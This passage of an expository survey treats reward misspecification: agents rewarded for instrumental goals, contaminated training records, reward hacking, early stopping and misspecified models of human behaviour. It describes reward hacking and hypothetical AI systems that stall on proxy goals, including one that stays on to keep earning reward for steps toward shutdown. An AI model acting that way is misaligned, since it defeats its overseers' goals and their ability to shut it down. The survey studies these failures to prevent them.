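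The hopeful argument in *On the fragility of values*, that a world run by an agent with a mixed utility could still be good, therefore works best when W is easy to satisfy. It works badly when people's needs level off but more resources keep increasing W. All these examples also assume that pursuing W harms people only by using up resources. If it also causes pollution, for instance, giving W even a small portion could do much more harm.

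### When the wrong utility rewards the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a W that comes from U itself, whereas W so far has had nothing to do with U. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she likes them or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. If health is the reason, an assistant should look for a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook them more often.

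Marklund and colleagues construct a world with three states, in which the agent can move or stay, to find out how much harm this confusion can do. From the common state, a move succeeds only with a small probability p. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. The table uses p = 0.01 and M = 100.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays | Value |
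|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability p | Remains | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains | 97.06 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state | 99.03 |

The true utility of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. The best policy always moves. It needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step at each goal, so it earns 100 − 1 = 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 at every step.

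The last column shows the value of each state under the best policy, which is the expected total of future rewards after subtracting the average reward of 0.97 per step. The common state's value is set to zero. At the terminal goal the agent collects 100, and subtracting 0.97 for the step leaves 99.03. At the instrumental goal it first loses 1 and another 0.97 for the extra step, which leaves 97.06. The instrumental goal has a negative reward but is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it leads straight there.

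Now let the agent's reward be a mixture of (1 − ε) parts true reward and ε parts value. At the instrumental goal, this reward is −(1 − ε) + 97.06ε, or −1 + 98.06ε. When ε is 2 percent, staying there yields about 0.96 per step and the best policy yields about 0.99, so the agent still behaves perfectly. When ε is 2.1 percent, staying yields about 1.06, more than the best policy's roughly 0.99, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

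The exact switching point is a share of 2.03 percent, where true utility falls from 0.97 to −1, a regret of 1.97. The bound from the mixture formula is tight here. Under W, staying averages 97.06 and the policy that is best for the true utility averages 1.92, so staying gains 95.14. Multiplying this gain by ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.0207, gives the regret of 1.97.

The critical share is roughly p + 1/M. In the case Marklund and colleagues draw, with p = 1/15 and M = 20, it is about 13 percent. With p = 0.001 and M = 1,000, it is about 0.2 percent, although the best and worst average rewards are close to 1 and −1. By their main theorem, any fixed share above zero gives the agent the worst possible policy if M is large enough and p small enough. The conditions in their proof, p < ε/3 and M > 9/ε², are stricter than necessary. For a 2 percent share they require M to exceed 22,500, while the exact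 calculation puts the switch at 2.03 percent with M = 100.

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically. A policy spends some fraction of its time in each of the three states, and since the fractions add up to 1, each policy can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The fractions the agent can achieve form a smaller, very flat triangle. Two of its corners represent staying forever in the common state and staying forever at the instrumental goal. The third represents the best policy, and it lies close to the edge between the other two because even the best policy spends only 1/102 of its time at the terminal goal.

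Average reward is a weighted sum of the three fractions, so maximizing it means going as far as possible across the triangle in one direction. The true reward points almost straight up, toward the terminal goal, and the farthest point in that direction is the best policy. But the triangle is so flat that tilting the direction slightly toward the instrumental goal makes a bottom corner the farthest point.

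Whether a 2 percent share is "slight" depends on the scale. The agent chooses among policies, and across policies average true reward ranges only from −1 to 0.97, while average value ranges from 0 to 97. If both functions are rescaled to have a range of 1 across policies, the wrong one makes up about 50 percent of the same mixture. The share looks small next to the rewards of the three states, because the mixture changes the reward at the instrumental goal by only 2 on a scale from −1 to 100. But the agent can collect the large terminal reward only about once in every hundred steps.

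### How people's choices teach the wrong goal

Designers sometimes add instrumental goals to a reward function because frequent small rewards speed up learning. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same targets and never finished the race.

Marklund and colleagues focus on rewards learned from people's choices. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behavior, and a program looks for a reward function that explains their choices. The program assumes that the probability of preferring a clip depends on the difference between the clips' total rewards. Marklund and Van Roy had proposed a different model of human judgment in 2024, in which people consider both a clip's total reward and the value of the state in which it ends.

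Suppose people do judge this way, and each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same starting state. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips and cancels out, so only the value of the final state affects the choice. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the usual method then learns the value function, up to an added constant, so the contamination share is 100 percent. In the three-state world with p = 0.01, any terminal reward above about 1.01 then produces the worst policy. Longer clips contain more of the true rewards, so the program learns some mixture of reward and value.

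There is evidence of this behavior in Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching the suspect. These cases show that agents can get stuck at a step toward the goal, but they don't show how small a share of value is enough to cause it.

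Two further examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats compulsive hand-washing partly by having patients resist the urge, first briefly and then for longer. If the therapist earns reward for each short success, curing the patient ends the rewards, so it may repeat the short exercises forever. In the other, people want an AI system to shut down. If it earns reward for steps toward shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

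Rewarding progress doesn't have to cause this problem. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that adds rewards for progress without changing the ranking of policies. The designer adds reward when the agent moves to a more promising state and subtracts it when the agent moves back. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal makes no progress, so it gets no extra reward. The advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, is also a safe choice in theory. But Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents performed poorly when their learned reward only approximated the advantage.

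The theorem applies only to the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble, though they have not proved it, wherever agents can rarely revisit the states with high rewards but can easily revisit states that are valuable only as a means. They also consider their definition too strict for real systems, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted sum of reward and value.

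### Contaminated records

Contamination can also enter through the data an agent learns its utility from. Suppose people rate each option many times, and a share ε of the ratings reflects W instead of U. If the bad ratings are spread evenly across all options, the averages are exactly (1 − ε)U + εW, and the bound derived above applies. But if they all fall on one option, their share of that option's ratings can be much higher than ε. For example, if an option has 2 percent of all ratings, corrupting 1 percent of the total is enough to corrupt half of that option's ratings.

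Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much damage this can do. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent cannot try things out and learns only from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. They assume an adversary that can inspect the records and replace a share ε of them with anything.

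Zhang and colleagues describe each state-action pair by d features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. In the simplest case every pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs. The agent acts for H steps and can earn up to 1 per step on average. They prove that every learning algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times d·H·ε. This holds even if the adversary changes only the rewards, and even if the learner decides in advance how often to sample each pair.

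The proof uses two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. Take d = 50 and ε = 1 percent. At least one of the 50 pairs must account for 2 percent of the records or less. In world A, that pair always gives a reward of 0, while another pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25. World B is the same except that the rarely sampled pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. About half of that pair's records in world B show a reward of 1, and these make up at most about 1 percent of all records. The adversary replaces those rewards with zeros, which makes the records from world B look just like those from world A.

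The learner loses 0.25 per step in world B if it chooses the familiar pair, and the same amount in world A if it chooses the rarely sampled one. Even a learner that divides its time equally between the pairs loses 0.125 (d·ε/4) per step in both worlds. The adversary may by chance need more changes than it is allowed, but the proof shows that it succeeds with probability at least 1/4.

The agent can earn at most about H in total. Ignoring the constant, the bound equals this maximum once d reaches 1/ε, which is only 100 features at 1 percent contamination. In Huber's problem and its modern extensions, by contrast, good methods have an error that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. A statistician in that setting uses all the data to estimate one thing, while the learner here has to estimate many separate rewards from one set of records, and the adversary can attack whichever reward has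 the fewest records.

More data doesn't remove the loss, because the adversary's budget grows with the data. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm whose loss with unlimited data is at most a constant times d·H³·ε, if the records cover all features about evenly and the noise in the rewards is moderate. This matches the lower bound in d and ε, but their results leave open whether the loss has to grow with H, with H³ or with something in between.

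When the records cover only some of the options, the guarantee depends on √ε instead of ε, the contaminated share of the records, so 1 percent contamination counts as 0.1 rather than 0.01. The algorithm avoids options with few records, and it needs to know ε to decide how cautious to be. Suppose 1 percent of the records concern option 1 and all show a reward of 1, while the rest concern option 2 and show an average reward of 0.5. Option 1 is better by 0.5 if the records are clean, but if an adversary has changed 1 percent of them, its true reward may be 0, and choosing it loses 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both reliably learn the best policy from clean records and protect against this case.

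In later work, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) limits the total size of the changes to the data instead of the share of records changed. Its lower bound uses a similar pair of worlds, in which the agent moves through a branching tree and the loss grows with the number of end points. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) extends the problem to records of people's preferences and uses the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues as a component. One of its guarantees requires a number of samples proportional to H^(3/2)·d⁵/ε³. For one step (H = 1), ten features (d = 10) and ε = 1 percent, this expression already equals 100 billion.

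These worst cases require someone, or some systematic bias, to concentrate the errors on the option with the fewest records. This can't happen if contamination is limited separately for every option. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) analyzes such a limit for an agent that chooses repeatedly among a few actions and learns from their rewards. At most a share ε of the rewards it sees for each action is corrupt. Much like Huber's, the agent's estimates limit the influence of extreme rewards.

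If the best action is clearly better than the others, the agent's average loss per round shrinks toward zero. For rewards bounded by 1 and a contamination of 1 percent, one of the paper's guarantees requires a gap of at least 0.375 between the best action and the next. If the gap is smaller than the contamination share ε, the adversary can make two actions look identical, and the agent may choose the wrong one forever. With 1 percent contamination and true success rates of 0.500 and 0.505, the agent then loses only 0.005 per round. Even without a minimum gap, the paper bounds the lasting loss per round at roughly ε/(1 − 4ε), up to constant and logarithmic factors. For ε = 1 percent this is about 0.0104, and it doesn't grow with the number of actions.

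## How far a utility can shift before the best choice changes

In the three-state world, the agent chose the best policy until the contamination share reached 2.03 percent, then switched to the worst one. Decision analysts find such switching points by sensitivity analysis. They vary one part of a utility function until the preferred option changes, then calculate the loss from switching.

### Break-even weights

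Suppose an agent books flights for people who care about price and speed. Each flight has a cheapness score and a speed score, both from 0 to 1, and its utility is w times the cheapness score plus (1 − w) times the speed score.

| Flight | Cheapness | Speed | Utility if w = 0.2 | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stops | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| One stop | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
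| Nonstop | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The nonstop flight is best when w is below 0.3, the one-stop flight when w is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the two-stop flight when w is above 0.6. If the true weight is 0.5, an agent that uses 0.59 still books the one-stop flight and has no regret. An agent that uses 0.61 books the two-stop flight and has a regret of 0.075. Raising its weight to 1 doesn't increase the regret, because the choice stays the same.

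This regret equals 0.75 × (0.6 − w), where w is the true weight. It is small when w is close to the break-even weight, so if a small shift is enough to change the choice, the regret is usually small, unless the multiplier is large. In the three-state world the multiplier was about 97, so a shift of two percentage points could make the agent lose almost everything.

The same arithmetic gives the value of learning the weight. Suppose the true weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Always booking the one-stop flight causes regret only when the weight is above 0.6, and the average regret is 0.0125. Asking people for their exact weight before each booking can't gain more than that on average.

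### Policies as corners

The flights have a counterpart in sequential problems. For each state s and action a, the visit frequency f(s,a) is the expected number of times a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted by γ. The value of the policy is the sum of f(s,a)·R(s,a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward. The frequencies have to be consistent with each other, because every visit to a state is either a start or the result of an earlier action:

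Σₐ f(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ f(s,a)·P(s′|s,a).

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the last sum runs over all states and actions. Both the value and these constraints are linear in f, so finding the best policy is a linear program.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the possible frequencies as a solid with flat faces, where each corner is a policy that fixes one action for each state. With 10 states and 5 actions, the solid has 10 × (5 − 1) = 40 dimensions. For the three flights, it is a triangle with a flight at each corner and random mixtures in between.

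A linear function on a flat-sided solid always reaches its maximum at a corner. If the reward shifts slightly, the same corner usually remains the best choice and regret is zero. If it shifts further, a neighboring corner ties with the first and then becomes the new optimum. Regret jumps at that point, whereas at a smooth maximum it starts small and grows with the square of the error. If the agent's reward moves in a straight line from the true reward to a wrong one, the regret of an exact maximizer rises in steps and never falls.

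### Rewards known only within bounds

Designers often know only a range for each reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret to choose a policy. For each policy, they consider the reward function within the ranges that makes its regret largest, and they choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the weight on cheapness could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Regret could then be as high as 0.65 for the nonstop flight, 0.40 for the two-stop flight, and 0.15 for the one-stop flight, so the agent books the one-stop flight. If it instead chose at random, booking the two-stop flight with probability 1/9 and the one-stop flight otherwise, its worst expected regret would fall to about 0.133.

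Most earlier methods maximized the worst-case value, which can be far too cautious. Suppose plan X is worth 0.10 under one possible reward function and 1.00 under another, while plan Y is worth 0.12 and 0.20. Maximizing the worst-case value picks Y, even though its regret could be as high as 0.80. Minimax regret picks X because its regret is at most 0.02.

To find the minimax policy, Regan and Boutilier first find the best policy against a short list of adversarial reward functions. They then search for the reward function that is worst for that policy, add it to the list, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse. The search is slow, so the exact method works only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well below 10 percent.

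Their program also asks users whether a particular reward is at least a given value. It chooses rewards whose range of possible values is wide and that the current policy or the adversary's policy collects often. In 20 random worlds with 50 unknown rewards each, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. At that point, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. Asking about the widest range each time narrowed the total to 15.6 percent of the original but lowered regret more slowly. In a problem of allocating computing resources with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of the pairs.

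A reward function can therefore be very imprecise in most places and still lead to the best policy. The guarantee holds only if the true rewards lie within the initial ranges and users answer correctly, as the simulated users in these experiments always did.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Numerical distance is a poor measure of how different two rewards are, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite order. STARC, the measure Skalse and colleagues propose, avoids this problem in three steps:

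1. Remove differences that change no ranking.
2. Divide each reward function by its size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

Step 1 removes two kinds of difference. The first is potential shaping, a method of rewarding progress from Ng, Harada and Russell. It gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for −Φ(starting state), which no policy can affect. The second kind moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, paying 2 for heads and 0 for tails on a fair coin is equivalent to paying 1 either way. The only other change that preserves the ranking of all policies is multiplying the reward by a positive number, which step 2 handles.

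One way to do step 1 is to replace each reward with the action's advantage over a fixed policy, such as acting at random. For a single choice, this means subtracting the average score. The table applies the method to four versions of the railway agent's utility. The distance is half the length of the straight line between the two standardized functions, so it ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

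| Agent's utility | Angle to true utility | STARC distance | Regret of a maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 added to every score | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions left out | 10° | 0.08 | 0 |
| Collision scored 0.8 | 76° | 0.62 | 0 |
| Collision scored 1.0 | 97° | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The agent that scores a collision at 0.8 makes the right choice despite its large distance. But if it started from the setting in which only train 2 turns, which it scores at 0.7, it would consider a collision an improvement. STARC is a measure of this broader danger. Take any two policies such that the agent's utility ranks the second at least as high as the first, and find the pair for which switching to the second loses the most true utility. The worst-case regret is that loss in normalized form. Skalse and colleagues prove that

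A·d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ B·d,

where d is the STARC distance and A and B are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. Any other measure with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors. The constants matter in practice, though. If B is 50, a distance of 0.02 guarantees nothing.

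Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds. A standard version of STARC, a distance between rewards, had a correlation of 0.86 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. This distance is harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the distance between the true reward and a copy that differed only by potential shaping should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the test rewards in the right order.

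### Rewards that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard. It calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the value under the agent's reward function never lowers the value under the true one.

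In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, its reward and the owner's utility form a hackable pair, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If it gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Rooms can safely be left out of the reward here as long as their total value is no more than that of any single room included.

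This works only if the robot never acts at random. If it can clean the attic with probability 0.5, doing so earns it 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns it nothing, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen. The railway agent that ignores collisions has the same problem. It ranks the four settings correctly but is indifferent between having only train 1 turn and a gamble with a 5/7 chance of a collision and a 2/7 chance of both trains going straight. The gamble is worse by 0.14 in true utility.

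Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable on a set of policies if no switch between policies in the set raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that if the set includes some policy and all small variations of it, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies, and if two directions differ, some small change in policy raises one value and lowers the other. The result still holds for the set of nearly optimal policies, because that set also contains a policy and all small variations of it.

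The paper also proves that useful unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies, such as those that fix one action for each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward function can keep the first one's ranking, reverse it or rank the policies equally, and none of these makes a useful unhackable pair. The correction is minor, since few realistic sets of policies lie on a line.

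The 2026 paper also gives a new proof of the impossibility theorem. The proof compares how the two values change as the policy's action probabilities change. Because it doesn't require the value to be linear in whatever the agent has wrong, it also covers an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of how the world responds to its actions.

For such an agent, the paper bounds how far the model's comparison of two policies can be from the truth. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's outcome probabilities for any action are off by at most 0.001 in total variation. When γ = 0.9, the model can value one policy above another by at most about 0.09 while the other is better in the world by the same amount. When γ = 0.99, that limit rises to about 9. Planning ten times as far ahead makes the possible error a hundred times larger, whereas with errors in the reward it becomes only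 ten times larger.

Whether a reward is hackable is a poor guide to regret. The robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom has an unhackable reward, but it may leave the kitchen dirty, which gives a regret of 1. Suppose instead that the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each. This pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner prefers the opposite. But a robot that maximizes its reward cleans all three rooms, so its regret is zero.

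Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability may be too strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if they conflict only over behavior that training would never produce, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change instead of washing dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable only if maximizing it leads to a worse result than the reference policy.

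### Stopping before the true reward falls

A hackable reward does no harm until training reaches a point where the two rewards conflict. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens. They simulated grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random worlds with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward R₀, and mixed in the other, R₁, in ten different proportions:

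R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁.

They then optimized each mixture with increasing strength, starting from nearly random behavior. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments.

That figure includes drops of any size and depends on the mix of worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail. Regret can also be large without a drop, since the true reward can level off far below its maximum. The experiments do show that drops can occur without a specially designed example.

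Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops using the angle between the two rewards, measured only in directions in which policies can differ. Suppose a robot decides each evening whether to clean the kitchen and whether to vacuum at night. The owner values a clean kitchen at 1 and night vacuuming at −0.2, but the robot's reward function assigns them 1 and 0.3. The angle between (1, −0.2) and (1, 0.3) is 28 degrees.

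At first the robot does each task with probability 0.5, which is worth 0.40 to the owner. Training raises both probabilities in proportion to the tasks' rewards until the robot cleans the kitchen every night and vacuums with probability 0.65. The owner's utility is now 0.87. The kitchen probability can't rise further, so training has reached a face of the solid and can only move along it, toward more vacuuming. By the time the robot vacuums every night, the owner's utility has fallen to 0.80.

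In general, the true reward rises at first if the angle between it and the agent's reward is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid. Each time training reaches a new face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is more likely when the angle is large, and late in training, when each step along a face gains less of the agent's reward.

These facts lead to a rule for stopping early. Suppose designers know that the angle is at most θ. At each training step, they measure how much the agent's reward rises per unit of distance moved in visit frequencies, and they stop when this rate falls below sin θ times the length of the agent's reward function. For the robot with θ = 28°, the threshold is 0.49. The reward rises by 1.04 per unit in the first part of training and 0.30 in the second, so training stops at the turn, with the owner's utility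 at 0.87.

The rule avoids a drop for every true reward within the angle θ, but it can also give up reward. If the owner valued night vacuuming at +0.2, the angle would be only 5 degrees, but designers who knew only that the angle was at most 28 degrees would stop at the same point and lose 0.07. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but lost an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

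### Errors in the model of human behavior

To infer rewards from what people do, a program needs a model of how people act on their preferences, and errors in the agent's reward often begin in that model. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without seeing a distant one. A program that uses the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's tests, using the wrong model of the person distorted the inferred reward far more than irrationality the program knew about.

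Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when the range of actions is continuous, a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a very inaccurate estimate of that person's reward. For any set of observed actions and any model, they can construct a person whose behavior is as close to the model as they like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

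The construction gives this person a strong attraction to the exact actions in the data. Each attraction covers such a narrow range that it barely affects behavior overall, but the program's data contain only the actions it affects. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the attractions have to match the data exactly and the data don't represent what the person usually does.

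Their positive result assumes that the person's real behavior and the model of it are both strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means the logarithm of an action's probability curves downward by at least some amount c as the reward's parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between real and modeled behavior, averaged over the states the person visits. A model closer to real behavior therefore gives a tighter limit.

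The guarantee can be weak for particular biases. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most 1 in size, and the program assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89. The formula Hong and colleagues derive for short-sightedness only limits the divergence to about 7.3 nats. A divergence that large would mean people's typical actions were over a thousand times as likely as the model predicted.

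The experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the program had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues made the program's model less like near-perfect play and more like the players' real behavior, the error in the inferred position shrank. They found no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred position.

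Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error with STARC and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that under any model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical behavior. For example, under a Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1, a person who gets 0.001 for going left and nothing for going right goes left 50.025 percent of the time, and 49.975 percent of the time if the rewards are reversed. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the observed behavior is therefore enough to mistake one reward for the other.

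Even a small error in the discount factor can be just as harmful. Suppose the program assumes a factor of 0.90 and the person's is 0.91. Potential shaping with a factor of 0.90 has no effect on behavior in the program's model, so the program can't determine from behavior whether the reward includes it. At 0.91, the same shaping is a penalty of 0.01 × Φ for entering a state. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the penalty is 10, which may outweigh everything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The same holds for errors in the program's assumptions about the results of actions. A wrong temperature does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

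Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they leave open how often log-concavity holds. These assumptions exclude the cases where the bound gives no guarantee. If shaping can change the reward without changing modeled behavior, then c is zero in that direction and the bound is infinite. In *Lunar Lander*, the only unknown was the position of the pad, which can be inferred from behavior because moving the pad changes how people fly. When a program has to learn a whole reward function, the reward can vary in many directions without changing behavior. Designers can rule those directions out by restricting which rewards the program considers, but this helps only if the true reward is among the ones they keep.

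## Rare errors and missing attributes

Designers who can't reliably infer a utility function can still test the one they end up with, Û. They can compare Û with people's judgments on a sample of outcomes and deploy the agent if the two rarely disagree. Cross and colleagues work out how strict this test must be to reject every catastrophic utility function.

### How strict the test must be

In the model, researchers train an agent, test its utility function Û, and then let it optimize the world with ever greater power. Û passes the test if it is wrong on at most a fraction β of the outcomes in a finite set X, with all outcomes counted equally. Û is catastrophic if maximizing it with ever greater power drives the true utility down to its lowest value in X.

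This has to happen for every optimizer. An optimizer here is any procedure that changes nothing at zero power, never lowers the expected Û as its power grows, and in the limit puts all its probability on the outcomes that Û ranks highest. Examples include the Boltzmann optimizer and a procedure that jumps straight to a top-ranked outcome.

Suppose people rate no outcome as perfect, so U is always below 1, and they don't rate all outcomes the same. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic Û can then pass the test unless β is below 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of outcomes. They construct this Û by raising the worst outcome's score to 1 and leaving every other score unchanged. The worst outcome now ranks first, although Û is wrong about only one outcome in |X|. A test with β below 1/|X| allows no errors, so only U itself can pass it.

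The railway junction has four settings, so the threshold is 1/4. A test that tolerates one wrong score in four passes the agent that scores the collision at 1.0. With 20 switches, β has to be below about one in a million, which random sampling can't practically establish. An inspector would need about 3.1 million random draws to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single wrong setting, three times the work of checking every setting once.

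Perfect outcomes make it easier for the test to rule out a catastrophic Û. If people give k outcomes a score of exactly 1 and U takes at least three different values, a catastrophic Û can pass only if β is at least (k + 1)/|X|. Such a Û must score all k perfect outcomes below 1. Its scores can't exceed 1, so any perfect outcome it scored correctly would be at least tied for first place, and some optimizer would choose it.

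Those k errors are not enough. If Û matched U on every other outcome, its top-ranked outcomes would have to be ones that it correctly scores at the minimum of U. Every other imperfect outcome would then also have that minimum utility, and U would have only two values. So at least one more error is necessary, and k + 1 errors are enough if Û scores the perfect outcomes at 0 and the worst outcome at 1.

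If the railway's owners gave 1.0 instead of 0.9 to sending both trains straight, the threshold would rise from 1/4 to 2/4. A test that tolerates one wrong setting would then exclude every catastrophic Û. But it would still pass an agent that scores the collision at 1.0, the same as the best setting. If that agent breaks ties with a coin flip, it crashes the trains half the time. Its utility function doesn't count as catastrophic only because some optimizers would choose well, and the strict definition in effect lets people pick the optimizer. In a companion post, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), Cross acknowledges that many functions of this kind pass the test however small the permitted error is.

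The protection also disappears if the test ignores small gaps. Suppose a score counts as wrong only when it is off by more than 0.01. Û can then give every perfect outcome 0.99 without penalty, and a single large error on the worst outcome again puts that outcome first.

### A thin spike

Cross and colleagues use the same trick in a continuous world, where an outcome is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Both U and Û are continuous and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. The test draws points from some probability density, and Û passes if the chance that it differs from U by more than α is below β. They prove that for every U and every positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic Û passes.

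The simplest case is a line from 0 to 1 with U(x) = x, so the worst point is 0 and the best is 1. Suppose the test samples points uniformly, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The construction has three steps:

1. Raise all scores below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower all scores above 0.95 to 0.95. No score moves by more than 0.05, so the test counts none of this as an error.
2. Add a spike that rises to 1 at the worst point, x = 0, and is 0.003 wide.
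3. Add a dip that falls to 0 at x = 0.5 and extends 0.003 to each side. Its only purpose is to make Û cover the full range from 0 to 1.

The spike and the dip together cover 0.9 percent of the line, so Û passes. Its only maximum is at x = 0, so an agent that optimizes hard enough ends up there, with a regret of 1.

A spike in one dimension looks contrived because it is so steep, but a spike in many dimensions needn't be steep. In 20 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.2 fills less than a millionth of a billionth of the cube, so the test would practically never sample a spike of that radius. Yet such a spike rises by less than 5 per unit of distance along any line to its tip. Capping the steepness of Û therefore helps much less in a world with many degrees of freedom than on a line.

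The theorem requires a test that spreads its probability over the cube. If inspectors always check the single worst point, Û can't peak there, but it can peak right beside it, where the true utility is arbitrarily close to the minimum. A limit on the uniform error would exclude the worst cases, but Cross, too, doubts in the companion post that anyone could guarantee such a limit.

### Existence and likelihood

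These theorems show that a catastrophic utility function can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues raise this themselves, and it is the main objection to drawing practical conclusions from the theorems. They concede that the function with the spike "is not particularly natural" and expect that under a strict test the most natural functions will be well aligned. They reply that catastrophe is probably still possible in practice, because it persists in a toy model where researchers can enforce guarantees far stronger than any available today. They want methods that rule it out even if its probability is small, and suggest designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

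*Formalizing the fragility of values* predicts that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate versions of human values that could end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome.

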